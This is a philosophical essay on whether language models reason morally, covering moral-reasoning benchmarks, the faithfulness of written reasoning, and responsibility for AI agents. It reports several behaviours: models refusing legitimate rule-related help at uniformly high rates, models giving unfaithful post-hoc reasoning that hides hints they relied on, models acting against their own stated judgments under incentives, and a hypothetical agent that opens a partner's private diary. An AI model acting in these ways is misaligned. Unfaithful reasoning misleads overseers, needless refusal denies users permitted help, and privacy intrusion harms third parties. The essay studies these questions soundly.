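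Zhu and Lazar accept that the scoring can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it, which is the fourth ability they describe. They claim that it shows more about the third, weighing considerations, but a response can meet many of the criteria by mentioning two considerations and saying that they conflict, without deciding which matters more. Their reanalysis removes a reason to think that models reason badly about morality, but it provides much less evidence that they reason well.

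### Judgments that fit together

Lazar now thinks that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". He considers coherence across cases a harder problem, because current models can easily justify any side of an issue. A person who says on Monday that trust matters more than worry, and on Tuesday says the reverse, should be able to explain the difference.

To test coherence, Lazar's group wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the last. An invented example would be saving one person, then ten, then a hundred. Models repeatedly chose between each rung and an unrelated good, such as protecting a forest. If a model has a settled view of how much lives and forests matter, it should choose the lives more often as their number goes up. The best models scored 70% to 80% on coherence, and a base model scored 10%. The models ranked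 the rungs of a single ladder with about 97% accuracy, so the incoherence came from comparing different kinds of good. Lazar suspects that the incoherence is worse for statements unlike those in the models' later training, but he hasn't tested this yet.

In another experiment, his group asked models for help getting around rules, some reasonable and some unjust or absurd. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition, and Grok refused very little even when the request was harmful. Claude and Gemini distinguished more between the conditions. This is close to the swap test that Haas and colleagues recommend, since whether a rule has any authority is a relevant detail. Lazar blames the companies' training rather than the models' inability to see the difference. If he is right, some models can recognise a moral reason when asked about it but don't act on it when deciding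 whether to help.

Newer results also give reason to doubt that success on written stories carries over to other settings. *ABHBench* (2026) puts models in the position of an android facing dilemmas from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Three quarters of the models behaved significantly differently when images were added to the text. Images can add relevant information, such as how frightened someone looks, so some of the change may be reasonable. Model versions that reason at length before answering weren't consistently better than versions that don't.

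### Whether the written reasoning produces the verdict

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text leads to the verdict, researchers can learn a model's moral reasons by reading it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls such text faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, and treats this as separate from whether the reasoning is valid. A bigot who honestly reports his reasons gives a faithful account of bad reasoning, while a press officer may give valid reasons for a decision that was made on other grounds.

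A model can also settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls a "pre-committed answer". When researchers pushed a model's internal state towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented false premises to support it, and sometimes stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that when experimenters hide hints in questions, reasoning models mention relying on them less than 20% of the time, though their stated reasoning is generally more faithful than that of models not trained to reason.

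Those experiments mostly concern questions with right answers. *MOREBENCH* tested moral cases by recording which of two actions a model chose in each of 30 dilemmas, then replacing the model's reasoning with an expert's essay and letting it answer again. Depending on the model, the choice changed 81% to 92% of the time when the essay argued for the opposite action, and 1% to 10% of the time when it argued for the action the model had already chosen.

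So the verdict depends heavily on what the reasoning says, but this doesn't quite support the researchers' conclusion that the models' own reasoning is probably faithful in moral cases. If someone slipped a forged memo into a judge's notes and the judge ruled accordingly, we would learn that the judge relies on the notes, but not how the judge's own notes come to be written. A model might lean towards a verdict at once, write reasoning to suit it, and then follow that reasoning. Kim and Flanigan found signs of this when they examined what models wrote after being told what experts or the majority thought about a moral question. In 81.6% of the cases they classified, the outside opinion had already distorted the reasoning. In another 16.0%, the reasoning reached the benchmark's answer but the model gave the other one, so the reasoning didn't determine the verdict.

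*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) provides better evidence that moral deliberation affects what models do. It studied models that judge one action right but choose another when given an incentive. Before acting, each model either thought about what was at stake or restated the situation in detail, within the same length limit. Thinking about the stakes brought actions closer to the model's own judgment. The remaining mismatch was about 72% as large as after restating in OLMo-3, and about 30% as large in Llama-3.1. This shows that not just any extra text would have helped as much. But in OLMo-3, about a third of the effect came from naming the relevant norm, which is more like a reminder than reasoning.

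Reasons that a model gives after its verdict deserve less trust than reasons it gives before. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study by Samway and colleagues of 640 variations on the trolley problem. Models that reasoned first appealed more to duties, while models that explained themselves afterwards appealed more to consequences. If a chatbot says that reading someone's diary was wrong and then adds "because it will damage your relationship", the explanation may have had no part in the verdict. People also often decide first and find their reasons later, and a good explanation can still be worth having.

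### Whose reasons the score measures

Anyone who grades a rationale assumes that its sentences have meaning. An answer can't be about obligations to patients unless some of its words are about patients. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that models' outputs are meaningless, the grades measure only what a reader would take the answer to mean. *MOREBENCH* used another language model as the reader, so on their view that model's "yes" and "no" would be meaningless too.

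This difficulty doesn't arise on Stone and Stojnić's account, because the sentences have their ordinary English meaning and a judge can score them like anyone else's. But the judge is then scoring the text rather than whoever produced it. The expert essays that the researchers inserted into the models' reasoning would earn the same score whether we credited them to the experts or to the models that then acted on them. Stone and Stojnić's stitching program could also earn a high score if it had the right passages to draw on.

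Haas and colleagues' definition of competence also requires the output to be *based on* the relevant considerations. For the diary reply, something in the model would have to represent the partner's trust and help produce the word "wrong". A chatbot could get full marks for a paragraph about trust even if it said "wrong" because its raters had liked stern answers.

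## Whether the question of content must be settled before moral agency is ascribed

According to the precondition argument, a chatbot that has no states with moral content makes no moral judgments, however good its paragraph about the partner's trust may be. Here is the argument in full:

1. Judging an act wrong means being in a mental state with the content that the act is wrong.
2. Moral reasoning moves between states with moral content, for example from the belief that the user betrayed their partner to the judgment that the user acted wrongly.
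3. A moral agent acts on its moral judgments and reasoning.
4. So a system that has no states with moral content makes no moral judgments, does no moral reasoning and is not a moral agent.
5. So we must establish that a system has states with moral content before we ascribe any of these things to it.

The existence claim (line 4) follows from the first three lines, but the priority claim (line 5) doesn't follow from the existence claim. Nobody can have measles without the measles virus, yet doctors recognised measles by its rash for centuries before anyone knew about viruses. Similarly, a person's words and conduct can be evidence that they have states with moral content. When a neighbour opens our letters, we blame them without first working out what gives their thoughts their content.

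A defender of the argument has to add that a model's words and conduct are not good evidence of moral content in order to reach the priority claim. This is partly right, because training on human text would make a model write like someone who judges acts wrong, whether or not it judged anything, just as make-up can give a healthy actor a convincing rash. But a doctor who suspects make-up can take the actor's temperature. Similarly, the possibility of imitation is a reason to look for evidence that imitation wouldn't produce, but not a reason to settle the theory of content first.

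### Meaningless outputs and empty states

Whether a model's sentences have meaning and whether the model itself has moral content are separate questions, and there are four possible combinations of answers. So even if a model's outputs mean nothing, it doesn't follow that the model can't be judging anything.

| | Some internal states have moral content | No internal states have moral content |
|---|---|---|
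| Outputs have meaning | Cappelen and Dever, presumably. The diary reply means that the act was wrong, and the model may also judge that it was. | Keshet; bibliotechnism. The reply can be true or false, but the model judges nothing. |
| Outputs have no meaning | No obvious defender. The reply is neither true nor false, but the model might still judge the act wrong. | Hattiangadi and Schoubye. The reply is neither true nor false, and the model judges nothing. |

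Stone and Stojnić belong in the top row, but their account of words doesn't commit them to either column.

The bottom left combination is possible, though it sounds odd. An agent could have an internal state that represents reading the diary as wrong and leads the agent to leave the file closed, while a separate program picks the agent's sentences at random from a list. Suppose the program one day picks "It was wrong to read your partner's diary". On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, the sentence means nothing, because no state with the right content explains why it was picked, but the agent still has the judgment. Some brain injuries similarly scramble people's speech and leave much of their thinking intact.

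So showing that a model's outputs are meaningless doesn't settle whether it makes moral judgments. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise, that models lack the relevant attitudes, matters much more here. If true, it counts against moral judgment even if Stone and Stojnić are right that the outputs are ordinary English.

### Ascribing content and agency together

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett would reject the order of questions in the priority claim. Davidson argued that we have to work out what someone's words mean together with what they believe and want, by looking for the combination that makes the best sense of what they say and do. Dennett proposed treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. On his view, the system has them if this predicts and explains its behaviour well.

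This view is called interpretationism. It allows for representations inside the system, but Dennett thinks an internal state counts as a representation because of what it contributes to the behaviour, as Fleig-Goldstein (2026) explains in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. Suppose an agent advises users against reading other people's diaries, leaves a diary closed when reading it would make its task easier, and opens it once the owner agrees. The hypothesis that it thinks reading a diary without permission is wrong would explain all three facts. If we accepted this hypothesis, we would ascribe moral content and part of moral agency at once.

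Keshet replies that a useful description doesn't make the beliefs meaningful for the system itself. Dennett would deny that there is any further fact about whether they are meaningful for the system, so this reply assumes what is in dispute. A better objection is that people ascribe minds far too easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an animation by Heider and Simmel in which viewers saw pursuit, conflict and fear in the movements of triangles and circles. People also credited ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, with understanding and empathy.

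Cappelen and Dever answer that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with current models. The review responds that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. Of these two objections, only declining accuracy should worry Dennett. He needs the ascription to keep predicting what the system does, but he doesn't count a pattern that never breaks down as an illusion. If a model's verdict changes when someone retells the same story in the third person, "it thinks the reading was wrong" may predict its next reply less well than "it continues in whatever role the conversation suggests".

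A paper by Adrian de Wynter (abstract in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism*, 2026) uses a simple neural network built in the video game Age of Empires II to argue that the same responses could come from many different materials, even LEGO, and that our interpretation of them might change with the material. Claims about a model's morality or understanding therefore need explicit criteria for measuring these qualities. This is good advice for interpretationists, who could otherwise adjust their ascriptions to fit whatever the model did. But we can set such criteria without a complete theory of content.

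Expressivism also changes the order of the questions. If a state gets its moral content by functioning as disapproval does, we have to ask how the model acts before we can settle whether the state has moral content. A weaker form of the precondition argument still holds, because the disapproval has to be about something, such as reading someone's diary.

### Agency without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoid the question of content altogether. In 2004 they proposed three criteria for being an agent, which Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, explain as follows:

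- Interactivity: the system responds to its environment.
- Autonomy: it acts without constant direction from outside.
- Adaptability: it changes its behaviour through experience.

Floridi and Sanders also want to widen the class of moral agents to include animals, legal entities and ecological systems, without requiring that they be able to deliberate about morality. On such a view, an agent that opened the partner's diary and sent the pages to the user could be a moral agent regardless of what its states were about.

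Formosa and colleagues doubt that current AI systems meet even the criteria for basic agency, since these systems pursue objectives that others set and don't learn from experience as they go. That doubt seems hasty for agents that search files, notice that a plan has failed and try another. Such agents interact with an environment and adapt at least within a task, even if their weights stay fixed.

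The main difficulty is that something can have a goal and respond to its surroundings without being blameworthy. We don't blame a bear for stealing food from campers, for example. On what Kenneth Himma called the standard view, a moral agent must also be able to deliberate rationally and know some moral requirements, such as that stealing is wrong. Floridi and Sanders can use "moral agent" for anything that acts and does good or harm, but the precondition argument isn't about moral agents in that sense. Calling a chatbot a moral agent in their sense also doesn't tell us whether to blame it.

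The philosopher James Moor's levels of ethical agent help show where moral content starts to matter. Formosa and colleagues illustrate them with toasters. One toaster burns your hand. Another has a warning light, because its designers wanted to prevent burns. A third, imaginary toaster turns on the light because it has worked out that it ought to warn you. Moor calls this third kind an explicit ethical agent, and reserves "full ethical agent" for something that also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Only the third toaster requires us to mention moral content, because we have to suppose that it represents a duty to warn, or something close to one. Formosa and colleagues think that a system without consciousness might count as a limited moral agent if it could deliberate in this way across a wide range of new cases.

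### Standards based on behaviour

Someone deciding whether to use a system may not need to know whether it is a moral agent. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that we needn't establish genuine moral understanding before deploying a model in a role with moral consequences. Brophy says we should ask whether the model reliably behaves as a human moral agent would, and proposes ten criteria for this. One is "moral concordance", meaning that the system's behaviour matches widely accepted moral principles. Others include sensitivity to context, sticking to a set of values, and corrigibility, or openness to correction. Brophy applies the criteria to imagined dilemmas for a driverless public bus.

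This doesn't refute the precondition argument, since Brophy assumes that language models are not moral agents and sets responsibility aside. But it limits the argument's practical importance, because a city can decide whether to run the bus without settling whether any of the bus's states are about duty.

Brophy's approach has its own weakness, which is that it accepts explanations a system constructs after its decision, under a standard called "sound confabulation". Suppose the bus waits for a passenger in a wheelchair because a door sensor is slow, but explains that everyone should have access to public transport. The explanation gives a good reason for waiting, but after an engineer fixes the sensor, the bus may leave without the next passenger in a wheelchair. The cause of a decision therefore matters even to someone who cares only about behaviour, because it affects what the system will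 do next.

Fleig-Goldstein makes the bolder claim that behavioural tests can identify a system we can hold responsible. Fleig-Goldstein thinks trying to read beliefs from inside a model is hopeless for the foreseeable future. Probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true can fail when the statement is negated. Another method infers a model's confidence from how likely it is to assent, but this works only if the model always aims to report the truth, so the method can't detect lying. We can't reliably read people's beliefs from their brains either. A brain scan that detected the thought of a dog on the mat wouldn't show whether the person believed it, wanted it or dreaded it.

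Fleig-Goldstein's alternative is to test for a commitment to a goal. Suppose the goal is to find out where the partner was on Friday without opening the diary. The test has three steps:

1. The experimenter changes a constraint on the agent, for example by giving it less time or taking away a search tool.
2. The experimenter checks whether the agent changes its strategy when the old one no longer works best.
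3. The experimenter repeats this with other constraints, to find out which ones make the agent fail.

Fleig-Goldstein calls the ability to keep adjusting in this way "meta-reflection", and argues that having it is necessary and sufficient for having a normative commitment. The constraints that defeat a system show how strong its commitment is. One vegan eats meat to be polite, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. If F(a) is the set of constraints under which a fails, then

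a is more strongly committed than b if F(a) is a proper subset of F(b)

So a must fail only in circumstances where b also fails, and b must fail in at least one other circumstance. Some pairs can't be ranked. For instance, one person eats meat only when a restaurant has nothing else, and another only to avoid an awkward dinner.

This test is a good answer to the demand that we identify internal content first, and it separates an agent that avoids reading the diary from a lock on the folder, which never has to change what it does. But it seems to measure how persistently a system pursues any end, moral or not. A burglar who finds the window locked and tries the back door passes the same kind of test. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that systems can be committed to any end, including winning at chess. We have to change the moral facts, as well as the difficulty of the task, to find out whether an agent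 leaves the diary closed because reading it would betray someone.

### Responding to moral reasons

One of the capacities that Semler requires of a moral agent is responsiveness to moral reasons, which has three parts:

- Sensitivity to ethical considerations. The agent picks out what is morally relevant, such as the fact that the partner has not agreed to anyone reading the diary.
- Recognition of moral reasons as reasons. It counts the lack of consent against opening the file.
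- Regulative control. It acts accordingly, and would have acted differently if the reasons had been different.

Semler distinguishes noticing something from counting it as a reason. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would hurt nobody. Aleks might notice that the injury is a moral matter, but he must also count it as a reason against the short way. People can have the second ability without much of the first. For example, someone may know that causing pain is a reason against an act but be bad at telling from people's faces that they are in pain. Semler's example of regulative control is someone dividing money between two people. She should be able to change the division if she learns that one of them has stolen from the other.

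Semler accepts the existence claim, since a moral agent on this account needs beliefs, desires and moral concepts. But the three parts make the priority claim less attractive, because tests for them also provide evidence about content. Suppose an agent leaves the diary closed until the partner consents, and researchers find an internal state that tracks consent. If they change that state without changing the facts, and the agent opens the diary or refuses to open it to match, this would be evidence both that the state represents consent and that the agent responds to consent as a reason. The researchers would not have to establish the first before looking for the second.

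Such a result would still not establish moral understanding. Semler notes that a person might recognise moral reasons, weigh them correctly and act on them by following a moral rulebook, without understanding any of it. So moral agency also requires some understanding of why acts are wrong, which Semler explains using Hills's six abilities. The evidence on existing models is best for their ability to list morally relevant features, and much more mixed on whether those features control the verdict.

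### Responsibility and commitment

Keshet argues against holding models responsible by applying the precondition argument to responsibility. To blame someone is to treat what they did as something they can answer for. A person who deliberately deceives you has committed to a course of action, but a person who hurts you during an epileptic seizure has not. Keshet concludes that responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", and that this kind of agency has two requirements.

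One requirement is intrinsic intentionality, which means having states that are about something for the agent itself. If you think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, you are mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is only malfunctioning, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. The other requirement is the ability to take one's actions as one's own, as people do when they break a promise and recognise that they failed to keep it. Keshet equates this kind of agency with the free will needed for responsibility, and argues that language models meet neither requirement.

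The phrase "for the agent itself" can mean two things. If it means that the agent must experience its states as meaningful, Keshet's argument assumes that the agent must be conscious, which Semler disputes. If it means that the states must guide the system's own processing, however observers interpret them, experiments like the one on Othello-GPT are relevant. In that case, Keshet can't rule out such states just by describing how a model computes its next token.

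Keshet considers the view that free will requires only that reasons control what we do, and replies that statistical correlations control what models do. But both could control a model. A network might have learned from statistics to give weight to consent, as a child might learn it from examples. We would find out by changing whether the partner consents and seeing whether the network's answer changes, since statistical training is compatible with either result.

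The claim about owning one's actions is harder to dismiss. Keshet points out that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two views or treat either as binding. A person who forgot every conversation might do the same, so part of the problem may be a lack of memory. But some models adopted moral answers they had never given because a user attributed those answers to them, and these models seem unable to tell reliably which judgments are their own.

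### Moral instruction

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang asks whether a language model could receive moral instruction, and answers "No. Absolutely not." His essay, "No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious", appeared in *The Atlantic* in June 2026 and is mainly about Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Chiang thinks moral reasoning draws on emotional responses, which come from a lifetime of making decisions, seeing how they affect others and living with other people's decisions. Because a model has no such history, he regards the constitution as a character sheet for a role-playing game, and thinks it can only make certain sentences more likely.

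Chiang bases part of his case on a description of how a model generates text one word at a time. 80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* objects that such descriptions can't show that a system isn't conscious, since we could describe a brain's workings in a similar way. They also can't show that a model hasn't learned from moral instruction. Kutasov and colleagues' training on ethical advice changed how models acted as well as what they wrote. If it did so only by changing the character the model plays, we still need to know what this character lacks that a pupil who accepts a moral lesson has, and we can't learn that from how the model predicts words.

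Chiang also argues that software can't be a moral agent because it can't bear the consequences of what it does. No court can imprison or fine it, and it can't lose its reputation or its friends. Chiang thinks this would be true even if the software were conscious and had the best intentions. If this argument is sound, we can deny that models are moral agents without settling whether they have moral content, so sceptics don't need the priority claim either.

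However, the argument seems to confuse whether someone is responsible with whether anyone can punish them. A castaway whom nobody will ever find is still to blame for murdering the only other person on the island. If a model isn't to blame for what it does, the reason must be something about the model, not only that our courts can't punish it.

### Whom to blame

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find out where their partner was on Friday, and it opens the partner's diary and sends the user the relevant pages. If the agent's states have no moral content, the agent itself cannot be blamed. Keshet would hold the designers, deployers, users and institutions responsible, and engineers should repair the agent as they would a faulty thermostat.

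This answer has a drawback for companies that want to sell autonomous agents. Fleig-Goldstein observes that a driver who pleads incompetence may avoid a speeding fine but lose their licence. Similarly, if a company says its agent can't understand why reading the diary was wrong, we have a good reason not to let the agent near people's private files.

The agent might instead have some moral content but fall short of full moral agency, as a young child does. Correcting it would then make sense as a way of giving it reasons, but other people would have to answer for any damage it caused. Chiang notes that parents usually pay for what their children break, and suggests that if Anthropic took the comparison with a child seriously, it could accept broad product liability for Claude.

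If the agent is a moral agent, we can blame it too, though some of our usual practices might be pointless. Semler says that praise intended to make someone happy is out of place for an agent that feels nothing, and the same presumably goes for punishment intended to hurt. The user who asked for the information and the company that gave the agent access would still be to blame, just as a person who hires a burglar is to blame even though the burglar is guilty too.

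So we have reason to hold people responsible whichever answer about content is correct, although how much blame each person deserves may depend on what the agent understood. The court in Hamm held the medical practice liable for its chatbot's claims without needing a theory of what the chatbot's states were about. Waiting for such a theory would mainly benefit companies that would rather blame their AI systems.

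### Whether to take a model's advice

When a chatbot gives moral advice, a user can rely on the reasons it gives or simply trust its verdict. Suppose it replies, "It was wrong to read your partner's diary, because you had promised not to." The user knows whether they made the promise and can think about how much it matters. They can do this whether the chatbot is a moral agent, judges nothing, or even produces sentences with only ersatz meaning.

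Taking the chatbot's word is different, because if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the chatbot has not asserted anything for the user to trust. If the sentence has its ordinary meaning but the chatbot makes no judgment, the user can at most treat the chatbot as an instrument, and there is no agreed list of correct moral answers to check it against.

If the model responds to moral reasons, its good advice in familiar cases is better evidence about new ones, because considerations such as trust and consent will come up again. If it has instead learned what raters like to read, its advice may go wrong wherever the raters' tastes diverge from the moral reasons. So the question of content matters most when the user can't assess the reasons and the case is unlike any that have been tested. Even then, showing that the model's judgments have moral content wouldn't be enough to justify deferring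 to them, because a bigot's judgments also have moral content and we would be foolish to defer to those.

Chiang would rather people use a search engine or a library to find out what ethicists have said, and ask other people for advice about their own situation. Chiang thinks handing ethical decisions to a chatbot will weaken people's moral reasoning and help them avoid responsibility. The danger seems real for someone who asks only for a verdict, but someone who let a wise friend make all their decisions would run a similar risk. Whoever gives the advice, the user remains responsible for what they do with it, including whether they tell their partner about the diary.

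Semler warns that if we object to robot judges, we can't simply say that they aren't conscious and so aren't moral agents. We have to explain what sentencing requires that a robot judge would lack. One possible answer is that a convicted person is entitled to a decision from someone who can be held accountable for it. That would be a reason to keep a human judge even if the robot's sentences were just as fair.
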